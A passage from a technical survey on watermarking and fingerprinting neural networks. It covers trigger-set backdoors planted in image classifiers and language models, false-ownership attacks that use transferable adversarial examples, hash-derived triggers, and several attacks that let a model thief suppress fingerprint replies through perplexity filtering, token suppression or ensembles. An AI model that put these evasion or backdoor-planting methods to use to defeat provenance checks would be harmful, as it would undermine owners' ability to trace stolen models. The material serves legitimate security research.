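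Triggers last longer when the owner trains them in from the start, but then he has no unmarked version to use in the test. He would have to train one for the dispute or keep one in reserve, which doubles the amount of training. The test also doesn't protect against an advance claim. The claimant in that case really did train a model of his own, so both he and the innocent developer can easily produce an unmarked version.

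### The proof that a set fixed in advance cannot match

A false claimant who commits to a trigger set before seeing the model has an early timestamp, so the judge has to rely on the triggers themselves. Adi and colleagues' proof of no trivial ownership is meant to cover this case. Because the commitments are binding, the claimant cannot change his set after he sees the model. The proof then depends on how many of his triggers a model unknown to him will fail to classify with the labels he committed to.

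Suppose the claimant commits to n₁ inputs that belong to the task and n₂ that do not. The model gives a wrong answer on a share ε of the task's inputs, and the judge allows the same share ε of misses. To be generous to the claimant, Adi and colleagues assume that whenever the model errs on one of his n₁ inputs, it errs in exactly the way he predicted. It still misses the other (1 − ε)n₁. On the n₂ inputs from outside the task, they assume that the model's answers are random, so with C classes it misses (C − 1)/C · n₂ of them on average. For any ε below one half,

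(1 − ε)n₁ + ((C − 1)/C)n₂ > εn₁ + εn₂.

The claim fails because the expected number of misses is greater than the number the judge allows. With ten classes, 100 triggers and ε = 0.1, the claimant can expect at least 90 misses, but the limit is 10.

The arithmetic is right, but both terms on the left depend on an assumption about how the claimant picks his inputs. An accuracy of 90% is an average over the task's pictures, so it doesn't apply to 100 pictures that someone has selected because models get them wrong. For inputs outside the task, Adi and colleagues explicitly require the claimant to choose them independently of the model.

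A timestamp doesn't guarantee this independence, even if it shows that the trigger set is older than the model. A claimant can train a few models for the same task, learn what they have in common, and fit the set to that.

### Triggers that match innocent models

Adversarial examples computed on one model often fool others trained for the same task, an effect called transfer. Liu and colleagues showed that transfer undermines even schemes that were not designed to rely on it.

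A dishonest claimant has pictures of the same kind as an innocent developer's training data, but has no access to the developer's model and doesn't know its design. The claimant trains a model and several others like it, then computes altered pictures that all of them misclassify in the same way. He commits to these pictures and their wrong labels, and publishes the commitment with a timestamp. When the developer later trains a model for the same task, it makes many of the same mistakes. The judge finds that the commitment opens correctly, that every label is wrong, and that both the claimant's model and the developer's model match the committed labels.

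In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the claimant's model on half of the training pictures and the innocent developer's model, which had a different network design, on the other half. The claimant used ten additional models to make his pictures transfer better. He could change each pixel value by up to 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is visible but leaves the content of the picture clear. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on ten ImageNet classes.

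They also tried to claim ownership of Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, without knowing its design or training data. They prepared their triggers using the CelebA face photographs. The table gives each innocent model's match rate beside two thresholds from the previous section, the mixed one and the extracted one, which is usually stricter.

| Innocent model | Scheme the claimant says he used | Match rate | Mixed threshold | Extracted threshold |
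|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Abstract images (Adi and colleagues) | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures altered by an encoder | 94.3% | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | DAWN (Szyller and colleagues) | 69.3% | 38.5% | 76.0% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Abstract images | 72.6% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | DAWN | 87.6% | 42.5% | 82.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition | Abstract images | 68.4% | 42.4% | 59.0% |
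| Amazon Rekognition | DAWN | 68.0% | 26.0% | 45.0% |

Every false claim passed the mixed threshold, including those for schemes not in the table. Liu and colleagues write that only the encoder scheme withstood any claims at the extracted threshold, but in their results the DAWN claim on CIFAR-10 also fell below it.

Calculating the threshold instead of measuring it would not have protected the innocent developers on the ten-class tasks from false ownership claims. Their models matched at least 69 of 100 triggers, and even the strictest standard requires only 46.

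The Rekognition result is weaker. The face task has only two labels, so a model that guesses matches half the triggers on average, and matches 68 of 100 by luck about once in 4,900 tries. The mixed threshold of 42.4% is below what guessing achieves, so passing it proves very little. A judge who allowed only a one-in-a-million chance of passing by luck would require 74 matches and reject the claim. With about 170 triggers and the same match rate, the claimant would have an even chance of passing this stricter test.

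The attack takes little compute. Training one of the additional CIFAR-10 models took 18 minutes on a single graphics processor, and computing the triggers took about 14. The claimant's model doesn't have to be very accurate, since one with 75.0% accuracy passed the mixed thresholds for every scheme against an innocent model with 86.3%. The claimant does need suitable data, and Liu and colleagues left open whether a false claim could succeed against a model trained on rare or private data.

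The match rates for the abstract-image scheme and the encoder scheme are identical in every test, which suggests that Liu and colleagues used the same altered photographs for both. Adi and colleagues' definitions allow this, since they require only that the labels be wrong. A judge who insisted on real abstract images would have rejected those photographs. The experiments do not show whether altered abstract images transfer as well.

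### What the judge or the innocent developer can do

The judge could check whether someone altered the triggers. Large changes are easy to see, and the filter that thieves use against adversarial triggers, described earlier, might also help. But detecting small changes that transfer between models is an unsolved problem, and a claimant can adapt the pictures to any detector they know about.

Innocent developers could use adversarial training to make their models harder to fool. When Liu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the match rate of the false triggers fell from 94.3% to 32.5%. Accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. They describe the defence as effective but with drawbacks. However, 32.5% is above their mixed threshold of 29.0% for abstract images, so the false claim against this developer would still succeed.

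A better check is for the judge to train several independent models and run the claimant's triggers on them. If the test also identifies all of these models as stolen, the triggers are bad and the judge rejects the claim. This works well against triggers that match every model. A claimant could respond by querying the judge's models and designing triggers that don't match them, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of disputes a claimant can bring or charging for them. The check also depends on timestamps, because without them a claimant can make triggers that match only the model he wants to claim, and the check won't detect them.

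Verifiable computation lets someone prove that they ran a program correctly, but it cannot prove where the program's inputs came from. The official procedure for generating triggers begins with collecting pictures, so a false claimant could start with adversarial pictures, run every later step honestly, and still produce a valid proof.

The judge can avoid the problem by drawing the triggers and giving them to the owner to train into the model, so that a claimant cannot choose triggers to support a false claim. But every owner then has to deal with the judge for every model, even though few models will ever be in a dispute. The judge also holds every owner's secret triggers, and a leak would expose them all. This method does not work for DAWN, because its triggers are customers' queries.

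DAWN's labels come from a secret key, but a claimant can still use them to make a false claim. The claimant computes the label that the key gives for a picture, then alters the picture until models give that label. DAWN is designed to keep a picture's label the same after small changes, and more than 88% of the altered pictures kept the key's label. The claimant then says that a customer sent them. Liu and colleagues suggest that customers could sign their queries, in batches to save effort, but a claimant could still arrange for a friendly customer to sign altered pictures.

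### Triggers from a hash chain

The failure of DAWN's labels suggests that a key should determine the pictures as well. Renjie Zhu and colleagues designed such a scheme in 2020, mainly to stop ambiguity attacks. The owner picks a starting picture X₁ and a key k, and computes the other triggers one after another:

X_l = H_X(X_{l−1}, k) for l = 2, …, L, and y_l = H_y(X_l) mod N.

Here L is the number of triggers and N is the number of classes. To compute H_X, the owner cuts the previous picture into blocks of 32 pixel values, appends the key k to each block and applies the hash function SHA-256. The 32-byte output becomes the 32 pixel values in the same place in the next picture. H_y hashes the whole picture to a number, and the label is the remainder after dividing that number by N. In a dispute, the owner gives the judge only X₁ and k, and the judge recomputes the whole set.

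All the pictures after X₁ look like random noise. If the claimant changes the starting picture or the key, every later picture and label changes unpredictably. He cannot make an adversarial example, because altering a picture breaks the chain. He can adjust X₁ until a model gives it the right label, but that gains him only one match. The other labels are effectively random, regardless of which answers the model favors, so an unrelated model matches each one with probability 1/N.

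Renjie Zhu and colleagues tested this on watermarked networks. With 38 triggers on CIFAR-10, the owner's set matched all 38, while forged chains matched 3.4 on average, close to the 3.8 expected by chance. With 20 triggers on CIFAR-100, the owner's set matched all 20, while forged chains matched 0.4 on average, close to the 0.2 expected by chance. Watermarking hardly changed accuracy, which went from 90.88% to 90.57% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.73% to 73.34% on CIFAR-100.

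The claimant can still try many seeds. If the judge requires 28 matches out of 100, one seed in 2.9 million will pass for any given model, and someone with a copy of the model could find such a seed within a day or so. At 46 matches he would need about 35 quintillion seeds, which is too many to try. The lower threshold is therefore safe only if the claimant fixed his seed before the model existed.

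An attacker might also timestamp millions of seeds in advance and later reveal one that happens to support his claim. This takes a lot of computation under Liu and colleagues' rule that his own committed model must match the trigger set. If each seed needs its own model and each model takes 18 minutes to train, 2.9 million seeds would take about a century on one graphics processor.

Renjie Zhu and colleagues instead set a strict threshold, so that a forged set would pass less than once in 10³² tries. They require 36 matches out of 38 for a model with ten classes and 18 out of 20 for one with a hundred. They justify this by assuming that each trigger has a more than 99% chance of surviving later training. In Adi and colleagues' experiment, only 72% of triggers survived when they adapted the model to another picture collection. At that rate, the real owner would pass about once in 2,200 tries.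 A longer chain with a lower threshold would protect the owner better without making forgery any easier.

A thief's filter can also recognise noise pictures easily, as the earlier results for noise triggers showed. The hash protects innocent developers from dishonest claimants but makes the owner's evidence easier for a thief to block.

### A key that makes new triggers for each test

A more recent proposal, *Defending Against Ambiguity Attacks* (2026), generates new triggers whenever the judge asks for them. The judge or owner takes any two ordinary pictures, rearranges the colour channels of one in all six possible orders, and blends each version with the other picture. For each of the six blends, a hash of the secret key and the picture's average colours determines 16 positions, which the owner turns white. The target label depends on the sum of those positions' coordinates. The group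 counts as a match only if the model gives the target label for all six.

If the judge supplies the ordinary pictures, the claimant can choose only the key, which he has already committed to. In tests on CIFAR-10, all of the owner's groups passed, compared with one group in eight for the most successful random forgery.

The comparison with older schemes is less convincing. The best forged chain against a rebuilt version of Renjie Zhu and colleagues' method matched 51.33% of 300 triggers on CIFAR-10. If the labels came from a hash, an attacker could not get that many matches by chance in any realistic number of attempts, so the result must come from how the experimenters rebuilt the scheme or the attack.

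The network's success on new pictures is also puzzling. A good keyed hash produces positions that look random to anyone without the key, and the network is trained on examples of the results but never receives the key. If it can still tell genuine patterns from forged ones on new pictures, the patterns must contain some regularity, which an attacker with enough examples might also find. The paper does not identify this regularity, and it says it did not test attackers who adapt their guesses to the model's answers.

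A more serious limitation is that the owner trains the mark into a small add-on, called a LoRA component, and leaves the main network unchanged. Customers use the network without the add-on, which preserves the service's accuracy, and the judge tests it with the add-on attached. A thief who copies the service's network therefore gets an unmarked copy, and training a new model on the service's answers doesn't transfer the mark either. To run the test, the judge would have to attach the add-on to the thief's network, which requires access to that network's weights. The experiments also don't test the add-on on a network that wasn't copied. If the add-on responds to the triggers by itself, the test would wrongly identify that network as stolen.

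### Proving ownership more than once

Even a successful claim can hurt the owner, because a thief can then train the model to stop responding to any trigger that the test revealed. Lounici and colleagues had already found that the need for access to the trigger set limited earlier defenses against forgery.

*Defending Against Ambiguity Attacks* also considers the danger that someone will replay revealed triggers as their own evidence of ownership. In its CIFAR-10 test, a replayed copy of a leaked hash chain passed verification as well as the original. A judge who checks timestamps and identities would reject the replay, so removal of the watermark is the greater danger.

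The simplest solution Adi and colleagues give is to prepare several independent trigger sets and reveal one per dispute. Each set must reveal nothing about the others. Abstract images with random labels meet this condition, so the owner in the running example can split the 100 triggers into four sets of 25. If the copy is unmodified, one set is enough for a false-alarm rate below 2⁻⁶⁴. If a thief has fine-tuned the copy until it matches only half the triggers, the judge needs more than 80 triggers to reach the same rate, which uses up nearly all of them in one dispute.

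To prove ownership any number of times, the owner would have to convince people without revealing the triggers. A zero-knowledge proof would allow this, because it proves that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement would be "I know openings for these published commitments, and this model gives the committed labels on nearly all of the committed pictures."

One of the judge's checks does not fit into such a proof. Whether a label is wrong for a picture is a matter of human judgement, and a person has to see the picture to decide. Adi and colleagues get around this with cut-and-choose, a technique that reveals a random part of the set to vouch for the rest:

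1. The owner commits to 4n pictures and labels, for example 256 of each when n is 64.
2. A hash of all the commitments decides which ones the owner must open, about half. The owner cannot steer this choice, and anyone can recompute it.
3. Everyone can check that the opened labels are wrong. The owner never trains these pictures into the model.
4. The owner trains only the hidden half into the model.

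If the owner included a correctly labelled picture, it would stay hidden with probability one half. The chance that 64 such pictures all stay hidden is 2⁻⁶⁴, so at least half of the roughly 128 hidden labels are almost certainly wrong. A cheating owner could keep making new commitments until the hash left all the correctly labelled pictures hidden, so n must also be large enough to make this infeasible.

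Cut-and-choose does not stop the advance claims described by Liu and colleagues, because their altered pictures all have wrong labels and the opened half would pass inspection. The owner would also have to show that the pictures came from a hash or from the judge.

These methods differ greatly in practicality. An owner could release portions today, with only careful storage. Cut-and-choose needs a few hundred hashes and some spare pictures, but it is useful only with the zero-knowledge proof, which is much harder. The proof has to cover every multiplication the network performs on each hidden picture, many millions of them per picture. Adi and colleagues left an efficient version as an open problem in 2018. In 2023, Liu and colleagues judged that proving a whole training run in a comparable way would take an overwhelming amount of computation, although a proof about trigger answers would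 be far smaller. *Defending Against Ambiguity Attacks* (2026) still relies on a trusted verifier.

Even an efficient proof would not suit the most common dispute, in which a thief runs the model as a private service. In Adi and colleagues' protocol, the owner and the person checking the proof both need the model itself, because they build the statement to be proved from its weights. They can do this if the model has been published or leaked, but a private service returns only answers, and to get those answers someone has to send the thief the triggers.

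## Trigger sets in language models

An unrelated ten-class classifier matches about ten of 100 triggers by chance. Chance matches are much rarer for a language model, which writes its answer one token at a time from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. If an owner draws a five-token reply at random from the 32,000 tokens of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, an unrelated model will match it less than once in 3 × 10²² tries. One such match is stronger evidence than 46 matches out of 100 on the classifier.

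In a language model, the trigger is a prompt, and a target reply replaces the target label. Researchers usually call such a pair a fingerprint, although the owner plants it in the model.

Getting the reply back is the hard part, because the thief controls the text that goes into and comes out of the model. He can put his own instructions before every conversation, such as an order to talk like a pirate, which makes the reply start with the wrong words. He can change the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. He can also have the model choose randomly among likely tokens (sampling) or have another model reword the answer. Honest services do most of these things too, so they don't reveal the theft.

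### Rare and scrambled tokens

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) uses ten prompts that no customer would type by accident. Each asks the model to decrypt a string of tokens, which the owner draws at random from classical Chinese, the Japanese names of Pokémon characters and the model's whole vocabulary. The owner keeps the strings secret, but the reply that all ten prompts share, the Japanese word for "hedgehog", is public by design. The owner fine-tunes the model on these ten prompts and 50 ordinary instructions with normal answers, which takes under a minute for a model with 13 billion weights.

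The owner should compute the loss on the reply alone. Training the model to predict the random string as well forces it to learn noise, which harms both its quality and the durability of the triggers. With the loss on the reply alone, 11 of 12 models kept every trigger after further fine-tuning on instruction data, and the other kept 75%. Average match rates were still between 87.5% and 100% when the models sampled their answers.

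Giving ten triggers the same reply encourages the model to learn a general rule, as it does with image classifiers. In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) sent 500 random token strings to a copy of Llama2-7B-Chat marked in this way, and about 66% produced the secret reply. The rate was 83% for Vicuna-7B, another open model, and zero for Gemma-7B. A thief who sends gibberish to a model with a high rate will soon see the same odd word repeatedly and can block it.

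Cai and colleagues use under-trained tokens, which are in the vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in the training text. To find them, the owner looks at the model's output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token, and picks the 2% of tokens whose rows most resemble those of tokens the developers never used. The trigger is a random string of 11 to 15 such tokens, and the reply is a random string of five. Fine-tuning rarely involves these tokens, so the trigger survived further training on four datasets. The model's scores on two benchmarks barely changed.

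Only one trigger goes into the model, so the judge's evidence is all or nothing. On Llama2-7B-Chat, 5.6% of random strings still triggered the reply. Cai and colleagues admit that a thief who has read their paper can search more efficiently. For Llama-2-7B, 2% of the vocabulary is 640 tokens, and the thief can find them in the weights just as the owner did. There are about 7 × 10³⁰ ways to combine 11 of them, but the thief doesn't need the exact combination, because some random strings also worked.

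### Replies chosen by a hash

A claimant who may choose the replies freely can record what somebody else's model already answers. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, leave the choice to a hash function:

1. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
2. For each question qᵢ, the owner computes Hᵢ = Hash(qᵢ ‖ Q ‖ R), where Q is the whole set of questions and R is the list of replies.
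3. The last byte of Hᵢ is a number from 0 to 255, and it picks the reply from the list.

Changing any one of the ten questions changes the replies to all of them. The owner has to keep only the questions secret, and they can be strings of ten random tokens or unusual questions in plain English.

The judge declares the model a copy if at least two of its ten answers begin with the right reply. Russinovich and colleagues put the false-alarm rate at about 1 in 22,000, assuming that an unrelated model matches each reply once in 1,000 tries. The owner can do without that assumption because the hash picks the replies effectively at random. The chance of a match is then at most about 1 in 256, whatever replies the model tends to give, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 1 in 1,500.

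Russinovich and colleagues calculate that guessing all ten replies would succeed once in 256¹⁰ tries, but their judge requires only two, which is weak protection against a dishonest claimant. Someone who can try thousands of question sets against a finished model should find one that passes, so the scheme, like the hash chains for images, needs an earlier commitment or a higher threshold. Four matches out of ten would happen by luck about once in 21 million tries.

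The training is designed to make the replies survive a thief's instructions. Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4 write many different instructions, and trained the model to give the secret reply under all of them. They also put random tokens before and after the questions. The loss is

L = L_fp + λ · L_KL,

where L_fp measures errors on the triggers and L_KL measures how far the model's token probabilities on ordinary questions have moved from those of the unmarked model.

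They then tried seven new instructions, including the pirate instruction, one to discuss only the weather, and one to start every answer with "ANSWER:". A trigger's strength is the probability that the model gives the secret reply. Triggers made of random tokens kept over 99% of their strength, and plain-English triggers kept 82.8% on average. Without the special training, the pirate and weather instructions defeated the triggers on every model. In the same test, an instruction to be courteous was enough to bring the strength of Instructional Fingerprinting below 4%.

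Whether random-token or plain-English questions survived fine-tuning better depended on the model. Russinovich and colleagues report how many queries a judge needs for a 99% chance of two matches. For a base model fine-tuned on general instructions and then on medical conversations, random-token questions needed at most 6 queries and plain-English questions up to 35. For a model that already followed instructions, random-token questions needed up to 25 queries and plain-English questions 2. The researchers conclude that random tokens last longer, but only the base-model result supports this.

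The cost in quality was small in most cases. Across four models and six benchmarks, the largest loss was 6.2%, on school mathematics problems.

Rewording does more damage. When GPT-4o reworded the questions before they reached the model, strength fell from 99% to 79%. When it reworded the answers, only two of ten triggers still matched, which just meets the threshold. A judge who required four matches would not have found theft. Russinovich and colleagues argue that a thief with such a capable second model might as well use it instead of the stolen one.

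### Natural questions with unlikely answers

Strings of random tokens are easy to spot. A filter can measure a prompt's perplexity, which is how surprising the text is to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens, its logarithm is

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the average surprise at each token given those before it. Ordinary questions have low perplexity, so an owner would prefer to use them as triggers. But a natural question with a random reply contradicts everything else the model has learned, much as a dog labelled "cat" does in a classifier. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, found that quality drops sharply once an owner adds more than 256 triggers of this kind.

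Perinucleus sampling chooses replies that are sensible but uncommon. Suppose the question is what to plant in a shady garden, and the model would begin its answer with "Ferns" with probability 50%, "Hostas" with 20% and "Try" with 12%. Together these tokens exceed the 80% threshold, so they form the nucleus. The owner takes the next three most likely tokens, perhaps "Moss", "Ivy" and "Begonias", and picks one at random as the reply. The method is public, but the owner keeps the questions and the chosen tokens secret.

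After each training step, the owner pulls the weights most of the way back towards the original model:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ̃ + λθ₀,

where θ̃ are the weights after the step, θ₀ are the original weights and λ is 0.75. A quarter of the training data is ordinary text from the original model. Both measures protect the model's quality, but at the expense of the triggers. The table gives results for 1,024 triggers in Llama-3.1-8B. The quality score is the model's result on a standard group of benchmarks, and the last column shows how many triggers survived fine-tuning on instructions.

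| Replies | Protective measures | Quality score | Triggers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Nasery and colleagues added 24,576 triggers to this model without a significant loss of quality. When they added 8,192, more than 60% survived fine-tuning.

The owner needs many triggers because each one is weak evidence. An unrelated model can match a reply with a probability of up to one in three, since the owner chose among three tokens. If half the triggers survive, the owner needs about 800 to keep the false-alarm rate below 2⁻⁶⁴, by Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 139 for the ten-class classifier. An owner with thousands of triggers can use that many and still have others if some leak. Nasery and colleagues assume that every trigger becomes public once a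 judge has used it.

A large supply of triggers also helps an owner who gives copies of a model to many companies and wants to know which one leaked its copy. If every copy has its own triggers, colluding companies can compare their copies' answers and refuse any question on which the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore give each trigger to each copy at random with probability 0.243. With 2,048 triggers, a copy holds about 498 of them and shares about 121 with any other copy. Colluders cannot notice a trigger that all their copies share, because the copies give the same answer to it. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluders, this method identified one of the colluders almost every time. The number of triggers needed grows very quickly with the number of colluders, but so does the computation required to run all their copies for every query.

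However, Perinucleus triggers are sensitive to instructions. When Russinovich and colleagues told a marked model to talk like a pirate, its match rate fell from 100% to below 10%. A setting in the published code raised the match rate to about 90%, but then the model no longer reliably followed its instructions on ordinary questions.

Implicit Fingerprints (ImF) uses longer replies. A language model writes an ordinary-looking text that encodes a secret key in its choice of words. Another model then writes a question that the text would answer but that an unmarked model would answer differently. The question and reply fit together, so neither looks odd. The judge still compares the replies word for word and does not decode the key.

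An owner can also plant triggers by editing selected weights directly instead of training the model. EditMF plants invented facts, such as the name of the hero in a made-up novel by a made-up author. The judge can ask for the name in many different ways, and an unmarked model has no basis for giving it. FPEdit links short phrases, such as "ML CONFERENCE" and "NeurIPS", a well-known conference. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) uses editing to plant prompts that mix two languages.

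### Rules instead of lists

In the schemes so far, the model memorises a list of prompts. Pattern triggers also exist for text.

In *CTCC* (2025), the trigger is a contradiction between two messages in the same conversation. For example, a user says that he doesn't like drinking water, and in the next message says that he drank three bottles of water today. The model gives the secret reply only if the conversation contains both messages. The owner fine-tunes it on about 2,000 conversations of three kinds: contradictory ones with the secret reply, ones with the same first message and a consistent second message, and ordinary ones. The last two kinds get normal answers, so that the model doesn't give the secret reply to the first message alone.

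On Llama-2-7B, the match rate was 100%, even after the weights were compressed to four bits each. Disturbing 10% of the input lowered it to 80%, compared with 75% for Instructional Fingerprinting and 68% for Chain & Hash. Average scores on 19 benchmarks changed little and often improved.

The owner can invent a new contradiction for every dispute, so leaking one trigger does little harm. But a thief who learns the rule can train the model to stop following it, as with any pattern trigger. Some customers will also receive the secret reply because they happen to contradict themselves.

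Other schemes have no fixed reply. One marks the model's answers on a single subject, such as health. For each token, a secret key selects part of the vocabulary as "green", and the owner trains the model to prefer green tokens after that token, but only in answers about health. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked answer of 200 tokens contains about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A marked answer might contain 147, which would happen by chance in about one in 10¹¹ unmarked answers. The judge needs the key to count the green tokens. *R-CoT* (2026) instead uses trigger words to switch on a recognisable pattern in the model's reasoning.

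### Prompts and words made from a key

An owner can derive the triggers from a cryptographic key, as in the image schemes that use hash chains. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, apply this to whole prompts:

1. A registration authority draws a random key of 128 bits and computes from it the weights of a small encoder, a network that turns a plain text into a scrambled string.
2. The owner fine-tunes the language model to recover the plain text from the scrambled string. The model writes the text in an error-correcting code, which adds spare symbols so that the judge can repair damage.
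3. In a dispute, the judge scrambles a new text, sends it to the suspect model, decodes the answer and measures how similar it is to the original text.

The encoder stays outside the model, so a thief who has the weights still lacks the key. In experiments on 12 models, every marked model passed the test. They still passed after attacks that deleted words, replaced them with synonyms or reworded the answers, and after attempts to make the model unlearn a revealed trigger. Wrong keys never worked, even one that differed from the real key in a single place.

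Xiong and colleagues also measured what marking does to a model's general ability, using SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks.

| Model | Unmarked | Instructional Fingerprinting | iSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 59% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama-2-13B | 60% | 49% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 49% | 55% |
| Amber-7B | 54% | 50% | 53% |

They call the loss minimal, which is fair for three of the models, but Mistral-7B lost nine points.

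The encoder consists of two linear layers, so anyone who collects enough pairs of its inputs and outputs can work out the function it computes. Xiong and colleagues claim protection only against a thief who has seen a limited number of pairs. A perplexity filter would probably flag the scrambled prompts, which are strings of hexadecimal digits.

For models that many parties train together, *EmbTracker* identifies which participant leaked a copy. Each participant signs a message with a private key, and a hash of the signature picks one word from the vocabulary. The server trains a secret response into the vector of numbers that represents a single word. Before sending each participant the model, it copies that vector to the participant's word. The server has to train the response only once, however many participants there are. In Llama-2-7B, this changes 4,096 of about seven billion numbers.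 The judge tries each participant's word on a leaked model to see which one triggers the secret response. Verification rates were close to 100%, and accuracy usually fell by no more than 1% to 2%.

The signature protects against forgery, but it doesn't hide the word. With only 32,000 candidates, a thief could try them all. Two participants who compared their copies could also see which vectors differ, and *EmbTracker* assumes nobody does this. If 200 participants had one word each, there would be a 46% chance that at least two shared a word, so a large group would need several words per participant.

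Cheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *VertMark*, also work on word vectors, in specialised models for medicine, finance and law. A signed hash of the owner's identity and a private secret picks eight rare words. The owner pairs each with a common word from the field and overwrites the rare word's vector:

E_new(rare) = E(common)/1.5 + noise.

The model then treats the two words as near-synonyms. The process takes about 11 seconds and requires no training. Scores on 13 tasks fell by at most 0.6 points. The owner keeps the secret and the list of pairs.

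The judge sends the same sentence twice, once with each word of a pair, and checks whether the answers agree. No reply is secret, so the thief has no suspicious output to block. But unmarked models also sometimes give similar answers to both sentences. For text generation, they did so on 3.4% to 21.8% of test sentences. The judge has ten sentences for each of the eight pairs, but the ten sentences for a pair are not independent tests. If they all matched or failed together, then at the 21.8% rate an unmarked model would match six or more of the eight pairs about once in 500 tries.

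### How strictly to compare replies

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, describe three ways to decide whether an answer matches the target reply. The judge can require the answer to begin with the reply, accept the reply anywhere in the answer, or look only for a keyword from it. If the reply is "Moss", an answer that begins "A good choice is moss" fails the first test and passes the other two.

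Strict matching makes evasion easy. Nasery and colleagues tested a simple attack in which the service suppresses the model's most likely first words. It defeated 80% of the Instructional Fingerprinting checks that looked at the start of the answer, but only 38% of those that looked for the keyword. A more elaborate version defeated 87.5% of the keyword checks.

Accepting the reply anywhere in the answer weakens the evidence, especially when the reply is short. The one-in-three limit for Perinucleus holds because an answer can begin with only one of the three candidate tokens. An unrelated model's answer about shady gardens could mention moss, ivy and begonias within a few words, and it would then match whichever one the owner had drawn. A judge who accepts the reply anywhere has to measure the false-alarm rate on unrelated models. This is much less of a problem when the reply is an invented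 name or a whole sentence.

### Ten schemes and a hostile service

Nasery and colleagues then attacked ten schemes. They assumed that the thief has the weights and knows the method, but doesn't know the owner's random choices and has no other model of the same quality. The thief wants the stolen model to answer customers well but fail the judge's test. Three of the researchers, including Nasery, had designed Perinucleus, one of the ten schemes.

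They found four weaknesses:

- **Verbatim checking.** The judge expects a particular string, so the thief only has to prevent that string.
- **Overconfident replies.** A model is far surer of a memorised reply than of an ordinary answer, and the thief can interfere only where he sees such certainty. This spares his customers.
- **Unnatural prompts.** A small language model can tell most machine-made prompts from customers' questions by their perplexity.
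- **Statistical traces.** A mark that many replies share also leaks into ordinary answers, where the thief can study it.

Two of the ten schemes, RoFL and ProFLingo, search an unmodified model for prompts that produce unusual answers. MergePrint searches for prompts in the same way and then trains the model on them. The table shows the largest share of trigger queries that each attack defeated.

| Scheme | Weaknesses | Queries defeated |
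|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | All four | 100% |
| Perinucleus | Verbatim checking, overconfidence, statistical traces | 100% |
| MergePrint | Verbatim checking, overconfidence, unnatural prompts | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | Verbatim checking, overconfidence | 100% |
| ImF | Verbatim checking, overconfidence | 100% |
| FPEdit | Verbatim checking | 100% |
| RoFL | Unnatural prompts | 100% |
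| ProFLingo | Unnatural prompts | 100% |
| EditMF | Verbatim checking | 94% |
| Watermark on one subject | Statistical traces | 65% |

Nasery and colleagues write in their abstract that they completely bypassed all ten, but their results show this for eight. Some of those eight results hold only under strict matching. When the judge accepted the reply anywhere in the answer, the attack defeated 95% of the Chain & Hash queries and about 90% of the FPEdit queries.

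The few triggers that survive an attack can still be enough to identify a model. Nasery and colleagues used 128 triggers for Chain & Hash, so an attack with a 95% success rate leaves about six matches. If an unrelated model matches each reply with probability 1 in 256, it would reach six matches about once in 78,000 tries, though accepting the expected reply anywhere in the output makes chance matches more likely. The 94% success rate against EditMF was measured on a Qwen model. On a Llama model, the attack defeated only about 70% of the queries when the judge asked each question in several ways. About five of the 16 triggers still worked, and an unrelated model would not be expected to answer correctly about even one of the invented heroes.

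The attacks did little harm to the quality of the thief's service. Filtering by perplexity left it unchanged, and the attacks on Instructional Fingerprinting and Perinucleus lowered it by less than 5%. The attack on FPEdit lowered it by about 10%, because editing does not make the model as overconfident as training does, so the thief has to interfere with more ordinary answers.

An owner cannot cure the overconfidence by training the triggers in less firmly, because fine-tuning then erases them sooner.

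The watermark on one subject survived the attack best. The thief could learn parts of the secret vocabulary because about 35% of the texts that the model wrote from unrelated prompts also carried the mark. After the attack, a typical answer was no longer convincing evidence on its own. But 35% of the answers still passed a test that an unmarked model should pass 1% of the time, so a judge who sends 100 questions would have little doubt that the model was marked. The thief could still work out which subject the judge asks about and block it.

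### Several models together, and newer designs

*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) considers a thief who has more than one good model. The thief runs three together, and the other two outvote the one that responds to a trigger, as in the combined digit classifiers of Hitaj and Mancini. Fu and colleagues tested two versions, one that combines the models' choices for every token and one that compares their finished answers. The table shows the average share of triggers that each version suppressed across six stolen models.

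| Scheme | Combining tokens | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 98% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 100% |
| ImF | 100% | 78% |

ImF did better when the thief compared finished answers because its replies read more like normal ones. Ordinary fine-tuning, which the designers of these schemes had tested, removed none of the triggers in the same experiments.

The combined service was at least as good as the best of its three models when it worked token by token. But all the models in the experiment were of similar size and freely available. A thief who has stolen a model much better than anything he can download would have to let weaker models override it, which would probably lower the quality of his service. He would also have to pay to run three models for every query.

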